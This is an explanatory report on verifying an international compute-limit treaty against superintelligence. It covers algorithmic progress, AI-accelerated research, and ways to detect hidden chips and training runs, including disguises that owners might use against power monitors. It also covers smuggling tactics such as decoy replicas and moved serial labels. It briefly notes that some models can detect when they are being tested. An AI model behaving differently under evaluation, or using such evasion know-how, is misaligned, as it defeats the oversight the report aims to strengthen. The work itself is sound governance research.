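Chips' inference performance is also improving faster than their raw speed. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that measured computing capacity in H100-equivalents would miss part of this growth.

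Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, follow the frontier closely. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. So if a company trained a model able to do dangerous AI research, governments might have only months before people could run an equivalent one at home. A ban that took effect before a company trained such a model would also apply to open developers. Training a model takes far more hardware than running it, so these findings do not mean that hobbyists could soon build ASI.

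### AI as a source of better algorithms

The threefold estimate describes progress by human researchers up to 2023. AI systems now do part of the research, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published several measurements of how much they help.

One measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different assumptions about how long people need for the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves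 could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

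These are good reasons to doubt that AI can replace whole research teams, but they give less reassurance that a compute limit would hold, because much of the work of making training more efficient has results that can be checked. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight.

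METR also examined internal data at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

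If algorithmic progress also doubled in speed, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. Training at a fixed compute limit could then match training that would have needed 81 times as much compute two years earlier, or about 59,000 times as much five years earlier. METR did not measure algorithmic progress directly, because its estimate for Anthropic covers overall capability, which also depends on how much compute the company uses.

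A shortage of compute could still slow automated research, because AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this view, since the extra research labour did speed up progress. But he thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, in which case a cap on training would slow the discovery of new ones.

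### Why treaty authors want to restrict research

Scher and colleagues would rather leave research alone, but they think a limit on compute cannot last without restrictions on research. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A sudden advance like the transformer could undermine the treaty before the parties had time to lower the limit. There may also be very different ways to build AI that need far less compute.

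In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows how many breakthroughs separate present AI from systems that can build smarter successors; it could be one or five. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that perhaps none can stop them from sharing results underground. But they guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

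That guess is plausible for companies, which need investors, staff and customers. But AI agents could make the remaining 0.1% far more productive.

### Whether new algorithms need many chips

A treaty would not need to police research if a shortage of chips would stop it anyway. To test whether a shortage could do this, Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the main training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then read the paper that introduced each innovation, added up the operations in its experiments where he could, and estimated the speed of the hardware.

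About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

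He counts every innovation equally, but a few matter far more. The transformer produced the largest gain, yet it was among those that needed the least computing power. Its inventors' published experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in about a day.

The figures could also understate how much compute research needs. They leave out failed experiments and much of the later work confirming that a method still works at large scale. They also exclude the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything done after a model's main training. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully and look for ideas that need less compute.

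Compute caps may work better in future. The compute behind innovations that used a significant amount was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is the upper limit in MIRI's draft. Half would still need less than that, but a ban would have to stop nearly all the important ones.

### How much compute superintelligence would need

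None of these trends shows how much compute ASI would take. Ho and colleagues measured the fall in the compute needed to match results that models had already achieved. No model has achieved superintelligence, so there is no starting figure to which that decline could be applied.

The amount of computing ASI would need is unknown, and it matters as much as the rate of progress. Suppose that ASI would take C operations with today's methods, and that algorithms become k times as efficient each year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be enough after ln(C/10²⁴) / ln(k) years. The table uses the slow end, the rounded central estimate and the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range for k, and adds a case in which research moves twice as fast.

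| Compute for ASI with today's methods (FLOP) | 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 5.3-fold a year | 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁸ | 16 years | 8 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 10³⁰ | 23 years | 13 years | 8 years | 6 years |

The last row describes a run that would take every AI chip in the world at the start of 2026 about two years. If research keeps cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a fixed limit would last the 30 years that Yudkowsky thinks alignment may need only if ASI took more than 2 × 10³⁸ operations with today's methods. The same chips would need over 400 million years to perform that many operations, in which case a treaty to prevent ASI would not be necessary yet.

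The formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at a steady rate and that enough of today's kind of training would produce ASI. Either assumption could be wrong. Efficiency gains might run out long before ASI fits under the limit. It might also be possible to build ASI with 10²⁴ FLOP today if someone found the right algorithm.

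## Engineering evidence on detecting secret AI projects

A limit on computing power works only if inspectors can find the chips someone might use to break it. They have to locate existing data centres, keep track of new chips, check what known chips are doing, and detect forbidden research. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for doing this and found that they concentrated on chips inspectors already knew about. Finding hidden chips received less attention, although it is the task that gets hardest as dangerous training needs less hardware.

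### Finding data centres

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, which analysts can pick out in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers or large chillers would look odd next to a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

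The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. It identified every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Any country with satellites can use this method without a rival's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it works down to 10,000 H100-equivalents, but their estimate rests on this single test, and they can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's upper training limit in under three days, so serious violations could go undetected if satellites were the only check.

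Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculated in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a cluster of 16 H100s and its cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about the same as 20 American homes. Electricity companies already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's electric utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and a civil liberties group has sued over the practice.

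Power companies can also find electricity use that no customer's meter records. They measure the power entering a local line and subtract what the customers' meters on that line record. Apart from small losses, any difference is unmetered use. In the early 2010s BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this method against illegal cannabis farms. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 farms existed at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The company eventually cut the yearly theft by more than 80%.

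A cluster with its own meter would be easy to spot because it uses power so steadily. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly flat pattern. Other clusters would not stand out in the records, so inspectors would also have to visit sites. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use enough electricity for this to be a concern. If k of N such sites contain a cluster, the number that inspectors must visit at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly

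n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

The table spreads those visits over two years, which is how long Parshall allows for the secret training run.

| Size of secret run (FLOP) | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, and its whole budget is roughly $600 million. A programme to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be affordable. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. A run just above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two clusters, and by the same formula, catching it would take about 91,000 inspections a year.

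A 95% chance of discovery within two years means that inspectors would take about eight months on average to find a cluster. In Gan's example of a pause, the leader has 12 months to respond to cheating at first, but less than six after two years. By then, inspectors working at this pace would find a cluster too late about half the time. Parshall also assumes that nobody falsifies grid readings or generates power privately, and that inspectors never overlook a cluster on a site they visit. Those assumptions suit a government policing its own territory, but are much less safe for foreign inspectors in a state that controls its electricity company and wants to hide something.

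### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres could be hard to find because distributed training may let many small sites work as one, but all the chips come from a few factories. Inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and follow it through packaging to a declared data centre, where they would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. The inspectors would need access to these sites, but no new technology.

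Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to work today. Making frontier chips is too large and complex a process for anyone to build a secret factory, and governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They also expect such tracking to remain manageable for longer than finding chips that buyers already have.

Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server in a known place would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timings from several servers could show which country the chip is in without revealing the exact site. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, so the check depends on keeping that key secure. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security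 before states could rely on this.

Even complete records of large clusters would not cover small ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that the draft treaty did not adequately address small, unregistered sites working together.

### How large a hidden project could be

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only about 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound could be too low, since knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is or how it is being used. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers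 had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025.

A reader discussing the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quoted the group's estimate of how much computing power China could hide from the United States at the start of a deal between them. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. Under those assumptions, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures do not account for later discovery. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it is still very uncertain.

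A project of that size could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two weeks at half its 16-bit capacity. An inspection programme that took months to find the project would be too late to prevent the run. But the project would be hard to hide, because it would draw roughly 1.4 to 2.4 gigawatts with today's chips, as much as one to two million American homes.

Two weeks of training might not bring a hidden project close to ASI. The AI Futures Project guesses that cutting compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower. If that ratio also held for the next tenfold cut, a project with 1% of the world's compute would advance about 36 times more slowly than one with all of it. That would be a large safety margin, but better algorithms would reduce it.

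### Telling what known chips are doing

The owner of a declared data centre could prove that it had broken no rule by accounting for its chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At half of its 16-bit capacity, an H100 performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 556,000 chip-hours. If inspectors could confirm how more than 92% of the month's chip-hours were used, they would know that too few remained for a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%.

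Inspectors could check an owner's reports by repeating part of the work on computers they trust. To stop the owner from changing its records afterwards, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every data cable that enters or leaves the cluster. Each tap would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the hash, and examine it in a facility that protects the owner's secrets.

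Random sampling would reduce the amount of checking needed. If 1% of an owner's records were false, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining such sampling with network taps and doing the checking on computers with no outside connection. AI chips can complicate the checking by giving slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so engineers must remove these differences or allow for them.

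Mathematical methods such as zero-knowledge proofs could, in principle, replace much of this equipment. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a statement about its work is true without revealing the work. But Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

Scher and Thiergart also favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a finished model sends out when it answers questions, which is only text. Inspectors could leave fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but allow very little data in and out. The group could still serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. The researchers think this would require physical access to the data centre and only minor changes to existing technology.

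No single method has to be perfect if several work independently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but they are not secure enough against states |
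| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to design and test them |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices check the total activity | Engineers still have to develop the sensors and the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready |
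| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | In use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they still expect a determined state to get around the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

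The most detailed recent test of a hardware layer concerns power meters. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The program recognised at least 96% of five-minute recordings of training and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could attach it to an existing data centre without relying on the owner's equipment.

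A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would still mean about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from a whole day. They also tested eight ways an owner might disguise training. The most effective one hid training in 73% of the recordings, but the program caught 87% of those runs within a day, with false alarms in about one run in 1,000. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model equally well.

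These results come from simulated power data, because Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data centre. Their program detects a rhythm in power use that some permitted work also produces, and it can't measure the size of a training run. The best evidence from real hardware comes from an experiment they cite, in which Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Treaty inspectors would rarely get such close access.

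Closer access would also reveal more secrets. An analysis of arms control in War on the Rocks argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Better software for analysing inspection data, for example, would catch more violations but also let inspectors infer more about legitimate work. The inspected state might then restrict access, which would leave the other side less certain and lead it to demand more access.

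### Detecting forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody was developing better AI methods. This is harder than finding large training runs, because AI research leaves little physical trace apart from its chips and data centres, and early experiments need few of them. Eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett studied. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Parshall's later results suggest that electricity companies could find some small clusters, but eight chips would draw half as much power as the smallest cluster he considered.

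Research may become easier to detect as it advances. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ideas are worth using. Scher notes that nobody outside AI companies has established how much a shortage of chips slows frontier research.

The number of people governments would have to watch depends on which jobs they include. The technical staff of frontier companies number in the thousands, while all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies would come to tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter.

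He also guesses that making the research illegal would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, a 90% cut in effort would mean that efficiency grew by about 12% a year instead of tripling. After five years, a training run at a fixed compute limit would then achieve as much as one with 1.7 times the compute could at the start, compared with 243 times without the ban. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the most committed researchers would be the most likely to continue and they could use AI agents.

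A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but once AI agents can do the research, it will need only chips and a capable model. Agents are also easy to copy and much harder to find than people. However, governments could monitor agents closely without violating anyone's privacy or freedom of speech, as long as they knew where the agents were running.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to help most in detecting secret projects. Governments could offer anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

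Whistleblowing is more likely to expose large projects. If each member had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 50 people would have a 39% chance of exposure that year, and one with 500 people would have a 99% chance. In reality these chances are not independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once.

Inspectors could follow up suspicions with interviews and searches. Researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments, which inspectors could look for with an international warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member state, but no state has ever requested one. Scher also suggests research into lie detection, though scientists have not shown that today's polygraph tests can reliably screen people.

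The measures he rates highest for known AI companies are automated. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations to inspectors, so that no foreign official would see the rest. Similar systems could flag requests to AI models for help with forbidden research. Many companies already screen requests for other kinds of misuse. It is harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers every copy of a model and that users can't evade it.

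Scher also values reviewing the code of every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a small cluster, but it would need many more chips to get the full benefit. If inspectors controlled all the large clusters, they could stop the group from using its discovery there. This would not help if the group had a large hidden data centre, so Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

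Testing finished models could provide a further warning. If models kept improving even though compute and research had supposedly stopped, somebody would probably be breaking the rules. But researchers can't predict precisely how capable a model should be, and some models can detect when they are being tested, so a surprising result would justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

Scher warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, while other measures would need very careful safeguards.

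### The time and money still needed

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, estimates that with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. They would have to build and install monitoring hardware, and set up a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results without leaking secrets.

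In 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave a shorter estimate for one device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, checks what the chip is doing, and can limit which other chips it connects to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tried to tamper with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Progress since then has been slow. Amodo Design, a hardware company building prototypes for Plan A, divided the work on network taps and re-running into 17 parts. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that tests some of the software, the company rated only four as active.

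The computers needed to re-run work would probably cost little by the industry's standards. Repeating 1% of the work of 20 million chips would take roughly 200,000 chips, worth about $6 billion at 2025 prices, and random sampling might require far fewer. The taps, sensors and secure buildings would cost extra. The years needed for development and testing would be a bigger obstacle than the money, because states would want to see the equipment withstand repeated attacks before they relied on it.

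If governments needed an agreement sooner, they could use people in place of much of the missing technology. Inspectors could stay in the data centres, count the chips and watch them on camera. Where doubts remained, the owner could switch the chips off, as the draft treaty requires. Inspectors could easily confirm this, because an operator can usually cut a whole site's power from one place. But switching the chips off would stop permitted AI services as well as forbidden training.

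## What chip export controls show about enforcement

Since 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from buying the chips and machines needed to train large AI models. This policy is the closest existing test of whether governments can control who trains such models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and added more rules in December 2024. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but about three months later the government agreed to let sales resume. That November, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused a rule covering companies tied to blacklisted firms. In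 January 2026, according to the Federal Register, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the more powerful H200 and began deciding case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that sellers had to certify that shipments to China would not exceed half of those to American users. In November 2026 BIS extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

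### How many chips got through

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

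The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times, varying the number of smugglers and the size of their orders. On one route, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. On the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk directly from server makers, and forward some of the chips to China. The researchers took their inputs from press investigations where possible, so their estimate extrapolates from a few known cases. As a rough check, they found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

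The median was well above the forecast in CNAS (2023), which said smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. The think tank wrote that the number would ideally stay in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

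Trade statistics also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, puts the total much higher. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which is roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips.

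Part of the evidence for chip smuggling is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The gap shows that servers reach China indirectly, but not necessarily illegally, because ordinary servers can legally take the same route. The prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

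Even Nvidia no longer denies the smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. But according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

### How smugglers got past inspectors

The largest prosecution involves servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for buyers in China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Prosecutors say the smugglers filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy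 the manufacturer's auditors, and used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them before a government inspection.

A contractor who helped stage the replicas pleaded guilty in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

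In one smaller case, Singapore charged three people over server sales worth $390 million. In another, described in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that the owner of a Californian company sold servers to the Chinese government itself. That case has not gone to trial.

These cases matter for treaty inspections, which would also begin with counting chips. Counting by eye is not enough if an owner can fill a room with replicas. Serial numbers do not solve the problem either. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes how smugglers copied them onto other servers before an inspection. Inspectors would need a way to verify each chip's identity, for example with the same kind of secret key that would let it report its location.

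Discovery was also slow. The alleged $2.5 billion scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges 29 months later, in March 2026. Investigators may have known about it much earlier, but in Gan's example of a pause, the whole response window starts at 12 months.

Chip smuggling succeeded partly because the United States spent so little on enforcement. In 2025 BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcing all export controls. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget to $313 million, but even that is about half of what the country spends on its workplace safety agency. The record is therefore better evidence of how poorly funded enforcement performs than of what a determined government could do.

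### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese companies have continued to train strong models under the controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they were six to seven months behind at cyber tasks in October 2026. These estimates measure different things, but they provide no evidence that the gap has widened, even though the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

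AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits chip export controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Chinese rivals find ways around them. Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls. Copying the leader's methods, as the follower does in Gan's model, also makes up for some of the missing chips. A delay of several months may be worth the effort for a country that wants to stay ahead, but a ban on ASI would need to achieve far more than that.

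The controls have worked better against Chinese chipmaking. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable Chinese models it examined, all built by 2025, had been trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons developers prefer Western chips. American limits on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. A treaty that controlled chipmaking equipment might therefore work better than one that controlled only chips.

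However, controls on chip factories have also had gaps. CNAS counted Huawei chips made by TSMC in Taiwan among China's sources of computing power, and in 2025 the United States was investigating TSMC's part in making them. A supply chain with very few companies is easier to monitor, but someone still has to find out who is behind each order.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without moving any hardware. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way. The lower figure about equals Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and the upper one is nearly half of all the advanced AI chips sold since 2022. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government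 cannot know how China uses this computing power unless providers have to check who their customers are.

The November 2026 rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, except for commercial recommendation systems such as those used by online shops. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

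The industry reacted within about two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. A government can evidently redirect much of the trade quickly by pressuring a few companies. But Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

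### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says the draft would ban exports of agents that serve national defence or critical information infrastructure, and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Exporters of less sensitive technologies would need permission.

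Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the rules would not apply to anything already public. According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry told reporters that one purpose was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Exporters had to begin registering some transfers immediately. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-linked account as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration within six days.

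So Chinese officials are already sorting AI methods into forbidden, restricted and free, as the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty would require. Unlike that ban, the Chinese rules would restrict only who may receive a technology, not its development. By exempting public work, the officials also accept that no government can take back what researchers have published. It is too early to judge enforcement, because consultation on the draft rules closed only on 15 November.

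### How a treaty would differ

The most important difference from a treaty is that China has no reason to help enforce American export controls. Chinese law lets people receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips if they pay the tariffs, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which estimates that distributors sold more than $1 billion worth in three months of 2025. Under a treaty, Chinese police and customs officers would look for the same chips. Many owners might declare them willingly, since buying them broke no Chinese law.

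Inspectors under the draft treaty would also have an easier job than American export officials in one respect. The officials let millions of chips go to customers around the world while trying to keep such chips out of one country. Under the treaty, any chip missing from the declared data centres would be suspicious, wherever it went.

Chinese help would be of little use if the Chinese government itself were cheating. The United States would have to rely on its own intelligence and on whatever inspectors could see, and the export controls are discouraging evidence about both. Outside researchers noticed the smuggling, but Epoch AI's high estimate of its scale is more than five times its low estimate.

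The controls have also changed with American politics. BIS published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, announced its end that May, and never enforced it. MIRI's draft treaty would prevent such reversals as long as both superpowers stayed in it, because neither could loosen its rules alone.

Export controls can be useful even if they leak, because they only have to reduce the number of chips China gets or raise their price. But a ban on ASI could fail because of a single project.

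### How many smuggled chips would matter

Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, enough for 41,250 clusters of 16, the largest size that MIRI's draft allows outside a monitored site. Most of those chips would do little to advance ASI if they were scattered among thousands of owners, so the danger depends on how many a single project could gather.

An H100 running at half its 16-bit capacity performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year. The table shows how many chips a secret project would need to finish a training run within a year.

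| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Share of 660,000 smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 63 | 0.01% |
| 10²⁵ | 630 | 0.1% |
| 10²⁶ | 6,300 | 1% |
| 10²⁷ | 63,000 | 10% |

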